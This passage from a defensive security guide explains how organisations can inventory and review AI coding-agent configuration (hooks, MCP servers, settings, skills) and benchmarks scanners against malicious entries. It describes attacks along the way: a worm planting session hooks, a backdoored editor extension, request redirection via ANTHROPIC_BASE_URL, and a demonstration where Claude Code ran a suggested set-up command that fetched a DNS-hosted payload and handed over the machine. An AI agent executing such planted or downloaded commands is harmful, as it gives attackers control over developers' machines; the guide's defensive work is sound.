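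Gal Weizman of Forever argues that the prompt doesn't give users a real choice. He told Help Net Security that an agent is useless in a project the user hasn't trusted, so everyone accepts, and the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". The tools' design gives his argument a good deal of support. VS Code disables agents completely in Restricted Mode, and the Codex dialog that PromptArmor described offered only to continue or quit, so a developer who wants an agent to help check whether a stranger's project is safe has to trust the project first.

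Dias's own evidence supports this. VS Code's first design opened folders in Restricted Mode with a discreet notice. In user studies, people missed the notice, thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. The team switched to a dialog that nobody could miss and let users trust a parent folder so it would appear less often. Microsoft has since made Restricted Mode with a banner the default again, and it is unclear whether people now understand the banner any better.

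The vendors also don't treat trust as unlimited permission. Agents in a trusted folder still have sandboxes and command approvals. VS Code and Claude Desktop both tried to keep a local page inside its project folder, a limit that would have had no purpose if trusting a project meant accepting everything it could do. Forever got around that limit with a background script that the check didn't cover. Anthropic also accepted as valid a report that Noma Security filed a day after Forever's, which seems inconsistent with the reason it gave Forever, unless the two reports differed in some way that Help Net Security doesn't describe.

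Weizman's "zero" goes too far, though. Restricted Mode protects a person reading an unfamiliar project against a folder-open task, and Gemini CLI's safe mode lets an agent work in a folder the user hasn't trusted. Figures on how many people look at a project before trusting it would help settle the matter, but neither Dias nor Weizman gives any.

The vendors' argument is strongest for a developer who knows where a project came from and intends to build it anyway, and weakest for a reviewer deciding whether the project is safe or a developer who trusted it a year ago and has just pulled new commits. Datadog Security Labs advises treating accepting the prompt as equivalent to running the project's set-up script. A reviewer who wouldn't run that script on their own machine should open the project in a disposable environment that holds no credentials.

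## Building the inventory

A trust prompt covers one folder for one developer, and the tools usually don't prompt again when the files in it change. To know what its tools would load, an organisation needs an inventory of every configuration entry in its repositories and on its machines, with enough detail to judge each entry and notice changes.

An inventory needs to list the entries inside each configuration file as well as the filenames. The Miasma worm added its hook to settings files that developers already had, so a list of filenames would have been the same before and after the infection. One file can also hold many entries, and the same entry can be in several files. SafeDep's *AI Tools Discovery* documents the command `vet ai discover`, which creates one row for each entry in each file. In SafeDep's example, Claude Code has four rows: one for the user's settings, one for the project's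 CLAUDE.md, and two for an MCP server defined in both the user's settings and the project's `.mcp.json`. If someone deletes the server from `.mcp.json`, the row for the user's settings shows that it will still start.

### What to record for each entry

The example column describes an invented hook that checks which versions of the team's build tools a developer has installed.

| Field | What it records | Example |
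|---|---|---|
| Path | The location, with the repository and branch or the machine | `.claude/settings.json`, payments repository, main branch |
| Scope | Project, user or organisation | Project |
| Reading tools and versions | Every installed tool that loads the entry | Claude Code 2.1.277, Cursor |
| Effect | Instruct, run or permit, and the event that triggers it | Run, at session start |
| Commands and addresses | The exact command, and the host of any web address | `node scripts/check-versions.js` |
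| Files the command points to | Scripts and imported files, each with its own hash | `scripts/check-versions.js` |
| Owner | The person or team that can explain the entry | Payments team |
| Git status | Tracked, untracked or ignored | Tracked |
| Content hash | A short fingerprint of the entry's text | `9f2c…` |
| Last change | The date when a scan first found the current hash | 14 October 2026 |

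The field for tools that read a file is a list because several tools can load the same file. Cursor runs Claude Code's hooks by default. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent in the Zed editor looks for other popular agents' instruction files and uses them as its own. The tool's version matters because an update can change which files it loads, as happened when Claude Code started to read AGENTS.md.

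Commit data is weak evidence of who owns a file or when it last changed, since Miasma's commits carried other people's names and false dates. A file's modification time is no more reliable, because a program that can write to the file can usually reset the time. The date when a scan first found the new hash is harder to fake. The owner should be someone who can answer for the entry now, even if someone else committed it.

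Each entry needs its own hash. Standing approvals change `settings.local.json` so often that people would soon ignore changes to a hash of the whole file. *agentsurface* (2026), an open-source inventory tool, stores a hash for each item and reports any whose definition has changed since the last run. The scripts that hooks run also need their own hashes.

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), from Google, groups files by whether they execute, instruct, connect or extend, which is similar to the effect field here. The first three match run, instruct and permit. The last covers editor extensions and plugins, which can have all three effects, so the inventory has to list what each package contains.

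Configuration entries often contain passwords and keys, and an inventory that copies these secrets gives attackers another place to find them. GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* reports 24,008 unique secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025. SafeDep's tool records the names of environment variables but not their values, and masks command arguments that look like tokens or passwords.

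Recording only a variable's name protects secrets but can hide the most important part of an entry. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe two suspicious settings files that used `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to send Claude Code's requests to third-party proxies. With only the name recorded, those entries would look the same as one for a company's own gateway. For settings that hold an address, the inventory should keep the host name and drop the rest, which may include a token.

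### Where to search

Repositories come first, because one copy on the server reaches everyone who clones it. The search has to cover every branch, because Miasma also infected side branches, and searching developers' machines would miss files on branches that nobody has checked out. `git clone --mirror` copies all branches to a scanning machine without creating a working folder, so no editor or agent there can load the files by accident. The search also has to include subfolders, because Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a malicious `tasks.json` in a `.cursor` folder inside two nested folders, both named `coding-challenge`.

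Working copies on developers' machines contain files that never reach the server, including `settings.local.json`, Git hooks, `.git/config`, and files in unpushed branches or in folders that arrived as archives. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with agent instruction or configuration files exclude all of them from Git through `.gitignore`, so a repository scan would miss them. Some search tools, such as ripgrep, also skip hidden and Git-ignored files by default, so a scan that uses them has to override that setting.

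The search can't rely on finding `.git` folders, because an archive may not contain one. It should also cover Downloads, the desktop and temporary folders.

A scan of working copies can itself start an attacker's program. To fill in the Git status field, a script might run `git status` in each folder, the command that GitSpawn exploited. For a folder of unknown origin, it's safer to read `.git/config` as plain text and leave the Git status blank.

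Home directories hold the user-level files, which apply to every project. The scan should first read the shell profile for `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` and `CODEX_HOME`, which move the folders it needs to search. It should match filename patterns as well as exact names, because Codex users choose the names of their profile files. A search for hooks would miss some commands. For example, OpenAI documents a setting that names a program for Codex to run when it needs a login token, and in OpenAI's example, Codex reruns the program every five minutes. Desktop apps may not use a hidden directory. On macOS, the Claude app lists its MCP servers in a file under `~/Library/Application Support`.

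Some developers store their settings in a personal repository and use a tool that copies or links them into the home directory. The tool can restore a harmful entry after someone deletes it from the home directory, so the inventory should also record the source repository. That repository may be in the developer's own GitHub account, which the organisation's repository scan doesn't cover.

System-wide policy files, such as `/etc/codex/config.toml` and Claude Code's managed settings, affect every user of a machine. The inventory should also record when these files are missing, because a laptop without the organisation's policy would otherwise have no entry. A file search won't find policy that comes from Anthropic's web console, but according to Anthropic, Claude Code's `/status` command shows which managed source is in effect and how it reached the machine.

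Container images can include settings that are in no repository, because a build step may download them or the image's publisher may have added them. The scan can list an image's files without running it by using `docker create` to make a container and `docker export` to write the container's files to an archive. The archive leaves out volumes, separate storage areas that often hold a dev container's home folder, so the scan needs to search those separately. It also needs to check the image's labels for dev container settings.

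The last part of the inventory covers CI runners. On GitHub's hosted runners, most of what an agent loads comes from the workflow files and the checked-out code. On a self-hosted runner, one job could leave a hook in the home folder of the account that runs the jobs, and the hook could then run in every later job that uses an agent. A search of developers' laptops would not find that hook because it doesn't cover the runner's account.

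Anthropic runs Claude Code cloud sessions on a fresh clone of the repository, which has none of the developer's user or local settings and none of the policy files on their laptop. If the organisation hosts the sessions itself, Claude Code also reads the managed settings file in the runner image. A strict policy installed on every laptop therefore won't apply to cloud sessions unless the organisation also delivers it through the console or the image.

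### How to find the entries

The search starts with known names, such as those in the earlier tables of paths. Robbes and colleagues built their list by reading each agent's documentation, looking at repositories that used the agent, and checking the names with GitHub searches. Their October 2025 list adds hidden directories such as `.kiro`, `.roo`, `.junie` and `.trae`, and names without a dot, such as `WARP.md`, `CRUSH.md` and the `memory-bank` folder that Cline users keep. Amp used `AGENT.md`, in the singular, which a search for the exact name `AGENTS.md` would miss.

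Such a list gets out of date quickly. Robbes and colleagues counted about a dozen agents in early 2025 and three dozen by that autumn. AGENTS.md, which once identified Codex, now only shows that some agent is in use. Robbes and colleagues therefore keep their list in a shared repository, with a period of validity for each name. An organisation can similarly record where each path came from and when somebody last checked it.

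The documentation for *agentsurface* warns that a wrong path finds nothing, which "looks exactly like a clean machine". To check a path, a team can install the coding tool in a disposable virtual machine, add a harmless entry through the tool's own menu, and compare the files before and after. The comparison also shows which other files the tool writes.

The next step is to list every directory whose name begins with a dot, then remove from the list those that belong to a known tool. The remaining directories might be caches or belong to discontinued products or unapproved agents. Reviewers should check directories found in only one repository or on only one machine before those that appear everywhere. In home folders, the scan should go one level deeper inside `.config`, where many programs keep their own subfolders.

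A recognised directory can still contain unexplained files. Miasma's dropper, for example, was in `.github`. The scan should list the files in a known tool's directory that the tool's documentation doesn't mention.

The last step is to follow references, because an entry can point to a file with any name. The scan checks each entry for commands, imports, symbolic links and settings that contain a path. In Codex, for example, `model_instructions_file` names a file of instructions for the model, and Codex resolves relative paths in that setting from the `.codex` folder, not from the top of the repository. A scan that starts from the wrong folder will report a missing file or, worse, read a different one.

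Some references have no fixed path. OpenAI's sample hook uses a Git command to find the top of the repository and then runs a Python script below it. The scan shouldn't run the command to find the path. It can resolve common patterns itself and mark the rest as unresolved for a person to review.

Each new file may refer to others, so the scan follows these references until it finds no new files. It can stop at an operating system program, a package with a fixed version, or a web address, which it records. If a package has no fixed version, the scan should record that too.

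If a reviewer then sorted the inventory by the file each command points to, Miasma's five launchers would appear together because they all pointed to the same script.

### Names that match by accident

Aider users often put their guidance in a file called CONVENTIONS.md. Robbes and colleagues left that name out of their list because most files called that contain coding conventions for people. That makes sense for counting agents, since false matches would inflate the total, but a security team that does the same could miss a file that an agent reads.

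Aider normally loads a file like CONVENTIONS.md because a settings file or a command-line option names it. If `.aider.conf.yml` names the file, it belongs in the inventory as an instruction file; otherwise it's documentation. The same test applies to a README that a CLAUDE.md imports. The test can miss a file that a developer names on the command line each time, so somebody should ask teams that use Aider whether they do this.

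Test data and templates also produce false matches. For example, a project that generates new repositories may contain `templates/.claude/settings.json`. Claude Code ignores this file when a developer starts the tool at the top of the project but loads it when they start the tool inside `templates`, and every repository generated from the template gets a copy. The inventory should therefore keep such entries and mark them as inactive.

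Recording the reason for each false match saves work, since otherwise reviewers will have to investigate the same match after the next scan. Each reason should apply to one file with one hash, because a rule that ignores every CONVENTIONS.md would also ignore one that an agent starts to read next month.

### From the first inventory to a baseline

A baseline is the list of entries that an organisation has reviewed and expects to find. The first inventory needs review before it can serve as a baseline, because it includes anything an attacker has already planted. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a repository scanner that can compare its results with a saved baseline, so that a team adopting it isn't overwhelmed by old findings. If nobody reads the old findings before saving them, a malicious hook that was present on the first day could stay out of every later report.

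Reviewing the first inventory takes less work than its length suggests, because many clones contain the same files. Entries with the same hash need only one review if the files they point to also match. Entries that run commands are also fairly rare. Galster and colleagues (2026) found agent configuration in 2,853 GitHub repositories, of which 2,586 had context files, 290 had settings, 75 had MCP configuration and 42 had hooks. If a company's repositories are similar, one person could read every hook and MCP entry in a few days. However, companies may use more hooks than public projects, and these counts exclude files that developers keep out of Git.

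Two people should approve any entry that runs a command or grants a permission. The owner confirms what it's for, and someone from the security team checks the command and the files it points to. A project's maintainers normally own its entries, the IT department owns managed policy, and each developer owns their user-level files. An entry that nobody will own stays out of the baseline. The owner's approval is probably enough for an instruction file that only describes coding style, but the security team should also read any that mentions scripts, downloads or settings.

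Public guidance supports this approach only in general terms. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, advises organisations to keep a trusted registry of their agents and periodically compare it with the agents that are running. It also recommends a registry of third-party components, a list of approved tools and versions, regular audits for drift in privileges, and policies that name who is responsible for the risk. The guidance doesn't mention hooks or settings files in repositories, so an organisation that follows it would have to decide for itself that a hook or an MCP entry counts as a component.

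The agencies don't say how often to make the comparison. This schedule is a reasonable place to start:

| What to scan or review | When |
|---|---|
| Repositories | At every push, on any branch |
| Entries that run commands or grant permissions on laptops and self-hosted runners | Daily |
| Container images | At every build |
| Unknown directories and the list of known names | Monthly, and when a team adopts a new tool |
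| Owners' sign-off | Twice a year, and when an owner leaves |

Repositories need to be checked soonest because an attacker can undo a change almost at once, as happened in the campaign that used stolen GitHub logins. On laptops, a malicious entry usually has to stay in place until the next session, so a daily scan has a good chance of finding it, though possibly after it has run. A major update to an agent also justifies a new scan, even if no file has changed.

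The baseline should be stored where developers' machines can't change it. *agentsurface* keeps its hashes in the user's home folder, where malware running with that user's permissions could replace them with hashes of its own entries. A copy on a central server avoids this, but the organisation then has to collect data from developers' machines.

### Developers' privacy

A developer's home directory can contain private data as well as configuration. Claude Code stores session history in the same folder as its settings, and Codex can keep a `history.jsonl` file next to `config.toml`. A scan that copies either folder would collect a record of what the developer asked the agent, possibly including personal questions. The developer may also use the machine for private projects, and even a folder's name can reveal something private.

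The scan can avoid most of this by collecting less. For instruction files and agents' notes in the home directory, a hash and a size are enough to show a change, and the developer can open the file if a question comes up. The text of an entry matters mainly when it runs a command, grants a permission or sets an address, and the scan can remove secrets from those entries on the developer's machine before sending anything. It can skip transcripts.

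Some tools already set limits like these. *agentsurface* never uploads its results, and it reads the manifests of browser extensions without opening the browsing history or saved passwords. A team can also publish its list of paths and let developers run the same scan themselves, so they see what it collects. This may improve the data, because developers can explain odd entries or point out folders the scan missed. Some countries require employers to consult staff representatives before monitoring employees' computers, so the legal department should see the plan early.

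### What each method can see

A repository scan reads files on the server. An endpoint query runs on every managed machine through an installed program, often osquery, which presents a machine's state as database tables. A local inventory tool runs on one machine and lists what it finds there. Some agents also have a status command that shows what they have loaded.

| What the search needs to find | Repository scan | Endpoint query | Local inventory tool | Claude Code's `/status` |
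|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on branches nobody has checked out | Yes | No | No | No |
| Untracked files on a laptop | No | Yes, at known paths | Yes, at known paths | Only settings files it loaded |
| The command inside an entry | Yes | Often not | Depends on the tool | No |
| Policy from Anthropic's web console | No | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the tool loaded the file | No | No | No | Yes, for one session |
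| Many machines at once | No | Yes | Only if someone collects the results | No |

General code scanners may skip the important parts of a repository. Zhang and colleagues note that two common scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, treat JSON settings files as opaque data. Their own scanner parses nine MCP configuration formats, including those of Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf. It can also connect to a running MCP server and read its tool descriptions, which the agent passes to the model but which aren't in the configuration file.

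Elastic's Osquery Manager integration includes ready-made queries for AI tools on Windows, macOS and Linux. The queries list agents, MCP servers, configuration files and recent changes to those files, but collect only metadata such as names, versions and paths. This helps protect privacy, but the results can show that a settings file changed without showing how. The team then needs a local tool or the developer to compare the entries.

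Elastic runs its queries in two ways, and confusing them can lead to wrong conclusions. Inventory queries return the full list every time, so they suit comparison with the baseline. Queries for file changes and running programs return only what has appeared or disappeared since the previous run. If nothing has changed, they return no rows, even when the machine has configuration files. If someone clears the Elastic agent's data folder, the next run reports everything as new.

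SafeDep's `vet` looks for known program names such as `claude` on the developer's machine and runs each match with a version option to confirm what it is. This fills in the version field, but it would also start a fake program that an attacker had placed under one of those names. Another local tool, *agentsurface*, can't start other programs, so it's safer on a machine that may already be compromised. However, in July 2026 it was at version 0.1.0, with no published release and one person reviewing changes.

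Another open-source tool, *stack*, is a read-only command that lists plugins, skills, MCP servers and hooks for Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Codex and Cursor, with their versions and sources. The source matters most when the developer doesn't recognise an entry. For instance, a plugin may have added an MCP server, and deleting the server without removing the plugin might not be enough. StepSecurity's commercial inventory also records which plugin registered a server, so a team can trace an unexpected server to its plugin and then find every machine with that plugin.

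All of these tools depend on their makers' lists of paths, so they're better at finding known entries than new ones. SafeDep's *Scanner Kinds* states that its skill scanner reports every subfolder of a known skill directory, so it misses skills in any other directory. *agentsurface* ends every run with a list of what it did not examine and a separate list of files it couldn't read. A team's own scan should do the same, because a permission error in one home directory would otherwise make a machine appear to have fewer entries than it does.

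A status command is the best check on the other methods because it shows what the agent actually loaded. If `/status` lists a settings file missing from the inventory, the list of paths is wrong. The command covers only the folder where the session started. It also requires a session, so in an unfamiliar project it belongs after the file search.

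## Deciding which entries are unexpected

Once an organisation has a baseline, each scan produces a list of entries that are new or different. Most have an ordinary explanation, such as a developer who added a rule and didn't tell anyone. A dangerous entry may be missing from the list because it looks exactly like the one reviewers approved. Reviewers therefore have to judge what an entry does as well as whether it has changed.

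### Unexpected, risky, misconfigured and malicious

These words describe separate judgements, and each judgement needs different evidence. People often use them as if they were steps on one scale, from slightly odd to clearly hostile.

| Judgement | When it applies | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | The entry is missing from the baseline or differs from it, and nobody can name an owner or reason | The baseline and the people who might own the entry |
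| Risky | The entry could do serious damage if someone misused it | The entry, the files it points to and the tool's documentation |
| Misconfigured | The entry does something other than what its owner intended | The owner's account and a test |
| Malicious | Somebody wrote or changed the entry to cause harm | An investigation of the command and of who added it |

An entry can fit several of these descriptions or none. SafeDep's questions about trigger, authority and grammar help show whether an entry is risky, but not who wrote it or why. The table gives a hard case for each pair.

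| Easily confused | Hard case | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected and risky | The database team registered an MCP server whose package has no fixed version | Risky, but expected |
| Unexpected and misconfigured | A subagent in the baseline has no description, so Claude Code skips it | Misconfigured, but expected |
| Unexpected and malicious | An approved hook hasn't changed, but the script it runs now steals keys | Malicious, although the entry matches the baseline |
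| Risky and misconfigured | A skill lists only a file-reading tool under `allowed-tools`, and its author thinks this stops the skill from writing files | Misconfigured, though the entry adds little risk |
| Risky and malicious | `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` sends all requests to a gateway that the company runs | Risky; with a stranger's host name, the same setting would be malicious |
| Misconfigured and malicious | Someone removed `failClosed` from a Cursor hook that blocks destructive commands | Unclear from the file, because a mistake and sabotage look the same |

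The inventory has a separate hash for each script, so a reviewer would see that the script run by the approved hook had changed. Scanning the new script for malicious code is a weaker safeguard. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) tested scanners on 40 malicious hook bundles and 40 harmless ones. A rule set that the researchers wrote for hooks caught 20 of the malicious bundles, the code scanner Semgrep caught 19, and the antivirus program Defender caught none. All three missed the same 19 malicious bundles.

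A baseline helps even less when the malicious item arrives as an update to approved software. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered build of Anthropic's editor extension, version 2.1.313, on Open VSX, a marketplace for editors built on VS Code's open-source code. Its code ran as soon as the editor loaded it, added the attacker's SSH key to the user's account, and opened a connection that stayed open after the editor closed. Cursor said its own marketplace offered the version for about 11 hours on 29 October and that at most 5,000 users were affected. An inventory would have shown only a new version number for a product the team already used. Comparing the installed package with Anthropic's own copy might have revealed the change.

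### Rules for flagging an entry

These rules apply to every entry, including those in the baseline. A match is a reason to look at the entry, but most matches will be harmless.

| Flag an entry if | Why | Common harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It is in a new hidden directory that nobody owns | The directory may belong to an unapproved tool or to an attack | A developer is trying a new agent |
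| It runs a command when someone opens a folder, starts a session or installs packages | The command may run before anyone has read it | A check of tool versions |
| It points to a very large or unreadable file | The file may hide a program | A build tool compressed the script |
| It changes the address that receives the agent's requests | Requests carry source code and a login token | The company moved its gateway |
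| It approves a broad class of commands or every MCP server, or turns off the sandbox | Injected text could use the permission | A developer wanted fewer prompts |
| It starts an MCP package with no fixed version | The program can change while the entry stays the same | Somebody copied the vendor's example |
| It contains invisible characters | They may hide instructions | Emoji, Arabic or Hebrew text |
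| The commit's author, date or title doesn't fit the change | An attacker may have forged them | Someone rewrote the history to tidy it |
| Its target script changed, or a protective rule disappeared | The approval no longer covers what runs | Routine maintenance |

For large files, the rule should check size and line length, because a list of known hashes goes out of date. SafeDep found that the encryption keys in Miasma's dropper changed between builds, so each build had a new hash but the same structure. A sensible starting point is to flag any script above 384 KB, roughly the limit of GitHub's code search.

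A rule for install commands also has to cover more than the `scripts` section of `package.json`. JFrog (2026), a company that sells software for managing packages, describes a variant of the worm that used `binding.gyp`, a file of build settings. If a package has this file and no install script, npm starts a build step that reads the file, which can contain a command.

The address rule has to apply to each change as well as the first approval. *Claude Code z krytycznymi lukami*, a Polish article on Check Point's findings, points out that any colleague with write access can edit the project's settings file. Reviewers should compare the whole host name with the recorded one, because an attacker can register a name that differs by one letter.

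A commit can be malicious even if its author and date look right. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* analyses source code for the worm that appeared on GitHub in June 2026. The code looks up who made the previous commit on a branch and puts that person's name on the malicious one. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the malicious commit to Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository came from a contributor's real but compromised account. It is harder for an attacker to avoid a mismatch between a commit's title and its content, as with the "update dependencies" commit that didn't update any dependencies.

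If only one rule matches, the reviewer can ask the owner. If several match in one commit, nobody should open the project in an editor or agent until someone has read the files as plain text. Miasma's commit to mantine-datatable matched the rules on start-up commands, unreadable files and commit details. The copies that Florescu found under his own name would still have matched the first two.

### How often ordinary projects match

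The rules on broad approvals and unpinned packages will match many well-meant entries. Kapner and colleagues, all at Red Hat, measured how many in *Scanning the Harness*. They searched GitHub for repositories that advertise or distribute agent tooling and found 9,295 candidates. After they removed those with no agent configuration, only instruction files, or very few components, among others, 3,171 remained. They classed 2,660 of these as setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP servers, and the other 511 as collections of five or more skills.

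| Finding | Setups (2,660) | Skill collections (511) |
|---|---|---|
| MCP package without a fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 0 |
| Broad permission to run commands, in a settings file | 67 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Broad approval of tools, in a skill | 101 (3.8%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| At least one of the three findings above | 409 (15.4%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| Subagent without a description | 22 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Skill without the standard header | 60 (2.3%) | 18 (3.5%) |
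| Skill header without a description | 4 (0.2%) | 0 |
| At least one of all six findings | 475 (17.9%) | 35 (6.8%) |

The security findings in the upper half are risky entries. The others are misconfigurations, some of them mild, such as a skill without a header, which Claude Code loads although other tools may not. None of the six categories shows that an entry was malicious or that its owner did not expect it. Collections have no MCP or settings findings because, by definition, they contain no MCP configurations or settings.

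The rates are higher among only the repositories that could have the problem. Among the 1,063 setups with MCP configuration, 24.5% had an unpinned package. Among the 533 with hooks or settings, 12.6% had a broad permission to run commands.

To check the scanner, the researchers used a separate script that downloaded the flagged repositories again and repeated each test. The script confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings that it could decide (98.7%). A language model then judged 158 cases that depended on context, such as whether a file was only a template. Finally, one researcher reviewed the findings by hand and agreed with the pipeline in 93.3% of 743 cases, which covered more rules than the six in the table. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76.

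Agreement fell to 70.7% and kappa to 0.23, not far above chance, on the 157 of those cases that needed the model's judgement. The high overall figure comes mostly from easy cases. The reviewer also helped build the study, so the comparison doesn't show what an independent expert would have decided.

The two programs also shared an error, so comparing their results didn't reveal it. The same team had written both and made the same wrong assumption about Claude Code in each. The Unix command `find` searches for files, but it has options that delete them or run another command on each one, so both programs counted a wildcard permission for `find` as permission to run anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, such a permission doesn't approve those options automatically. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings and took 15 setups off the list. A company that writes its own rules can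 avoid this by testing each permission in the version of the tool its developers use.

Some of the more ambitious rules did badly. One looked for components that could pass a credential to the network, but none of the six repositories it flagged had the problem. Another flagged references to missing files in 33.1% of setups. In a sample of 112 of these alerts, 42 concerned files that the agent was supposed to create. So many false alarms would make the useful alerts hard to find.

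Kapner and colleagues didn't measure whether any tool loaded the entries, whether a sandbox or deny rule would have limited them, or whether they caused harm. They also didn't measure recall, the share of real problems the scanner finds, so the true rates could be higher.

If a company had 400 repositories like the setups in the study, a rate of 15.4% would mean about 62 had at least one risky entry. About 39 would have an unpinned MCP package, 15 a skill with broad approvals and 10 a broad permission in a settings file, with a little overlap. Reviewing the 62 repositories at 15 minutes each would take about two working days.

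That estimate is rough because the researchers didn't sample at random. They chose public projects that advertise their agent tooling and excluded those with only an instruction file, which may be the most common kind of repository in a company. If only 100 of the 400 repositories combine several components, the estimate falls to about 15. If all 400 use MCP servers, unpinned packages alone would affect about 98.

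### What scanners add

Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, can automate part of this work. Eleven of its 57 rules concern MCP. Seven of those check for problems like access to too many files, a server from an unverified source, exposed secrets, or a missing sandbox or login. The other four look for signs of an attack: a tool that copies the name of another server's tool, a poisoned tool description, injected arguments, and differences from a saved baseline.

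Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1. It marks findings of 0.92 or more as "block", those of 0.60 or more as "warn" and those of 0.30 or more as "info", and suppresses the rest. The score reflects confidence in the detection, so an obvious minor flaw can rank above a dangerous entry that is harder to recognise.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on 22 samples with 42 known flaws.

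| Scanner | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 of 42 | 6 |
| Bandit | 11 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 10 of 42 | 0 |

The paper's Bandit row lists 11 flaws found and 26 missed, which makes 37 rather than 42. The published recall of 29.7% is 11 out of 37; out of 42, it would be 26.2%. The error barely affects the comparison, but the researchers built the test set themselves, and a scanner usually does better on its makers' examples than on other people's projects.

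The configuration checks were also weaker than the overall result suggests. All six false alarms came from the MCP rules, which had only about ten real flaws to find. One of the two missed flaws was a password in a Markdown file, the format of most instruction files. The paper describes no rules for session hooks or folder-open tasks, so a team would need other checks for the kinds of entries Miasma used.

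The same trade-off is more severe for skill scanners. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested others on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Tested in | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| YARA | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 73 of 80 | 49 of 60 |
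| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 26 of 80 | 17 of 60 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | *MalSkillBench* | 28.7% | 82 of 4,000 |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 4 of 4,000 |

Suppose a company has 1,000 skills, five of them malicious. At these rates, Cisco's scanner would find four or five of the malicious ones but also flag about 550 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. VirusTotal would raise about one false alarm and find only one of the five. According to *MalSkillBench*, detection rates are low because the harmful step is often a plausible instruction in ordinary language, with no recognisable code to detect.

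Running several scanners isn't enough to decide which entries are unexpected, because scanners rarely agree on what to flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc and Paz, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 public skills. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 0.69% of all the skills. The comparison doesn't show which scanner was right. A team can use a flag to decide what to read first, but a clean result isn't enough to approve an entry that runs commands.

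### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, an online shop has a repository called `orders`, and its developers use Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. A scan finds ten entries in hidden files and directories, and a reviewer makes a first judgement on each.

| | Entry | Judgement | Reason | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `.claude/settings.json`: a hook runs `node scripts/check-versions.js` at session start | Unexpected | The entry matches the baseline, but the script's hash has changed | Read the changes and ask the owner |
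| 2 | `.claude/settings.json`: the allow list covers every `python` command | Risky, expected | The data team registered it for two scripts | Approve only those scripts |
| 3 | `.claude/settings.json`: `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` names a new host | Unexpected, possibly malicious | The baseline lists the company's gateway | Tell developers not to open the project, and ask the gateway team |
| 4 | `.mcp.json`: a documentation server has no fixed version | Risky, expected | The package could change without review | Fix the version that the team reviewed |
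| 5 | `.claude/agents/reviewer.md`: a subagent has no description | Misconfigured | Claude Code skips it, so the reviews its owner relies on don't happen | Add a description and test it |
| 6 | `.claude/settings.local.json` is in Git | Misconfigured | An approved command contains a database password | Replace the password, remove the file from Git and add an ignore rule |
| 7 | `.cursor/rules/naming.mdc` is new | Harmless | It covers only naming style, and a developer says she added it | Add it to the baseline |
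| 8 | `.vscode/tasks.json`: a task starts a test server when the folder opens | Risky, expected | It has an owner and a short, readable script | Have developers start it by hand |
| 9 | `.github/copilot-instructions.md` contains invisible characters | Harmless | They join the parts of an emoji | Record the reason for this file and hash |
| 10 | `.gemini/settings.json`: a hook runs `.github/init.js` at session start | Malicious | Nobody uses Gemini CLI, the script is a single 3 MB line, and the commit claims to update dependencies | Start the incident response |

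The reviewer should deal with entries 1, 3 and 10 first. The Python permission has an owner and can wait a day, though sorting by risk alone could put it at the top.

The owner of the version check says she added a test for a new release of Node, and the diff shows no other change, so the reviewer records the new hash. The gateway team says the gateway's address hasn't changed. The new address came from a commit made under a colleague's account, and he says he didn't make that commit. The reviewer now treats the address as malicious too, and the response has to cover the colleague's account and computer as well as the repository.

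### A repository with no malicious command in it

The malicious script in the example was among the files, but it doesn't have to be. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, showed this in June 2026 in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. They built a repository with ordinary set-up notes and a Python package that would not run until the user initialised it. The package's error message gave the command for doing so. That command started a short script, which looked up a configuration value and ran it as a command.

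The value was in a DNS TXT record, which holds free text that the domain's owner can change at any time. When the researchers asked Claude Code to get the project running, it installed the package, hit the error and ran the suggested command, treating it as a normal fix. The text from the DNS record then gave the researchers remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions.

This chain did not depend on a hook, a permission or a hidden directory, so an inventory of configuration files would have had no entry to flag unless an instruction file pointed to the set-up notes. A reviewer who read the set-up script could have objected to the line that ran whatever the lookup returned. Hall and Engelbrecht are right, though, that neither a scanner nor a human reviewer could have found the harmful command itself.

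A script that runs text from the network is a finding even if the record's current value is harmless, because an attacker can publish harmless text during the review and replace it afterwards. This rule will also flag some legitimate installers, which download and run programs in much the same way.

The post describes one demonstration and doesn't report how often Claude Code followed the chain or which commands the user had approved in advance. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users everything a set-up command will run, including scripts it calls and text it downloads. Until agents do that, an unfamiliar project is safer to set up on a disposable machine with no credentials.

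### After a confirmed finding

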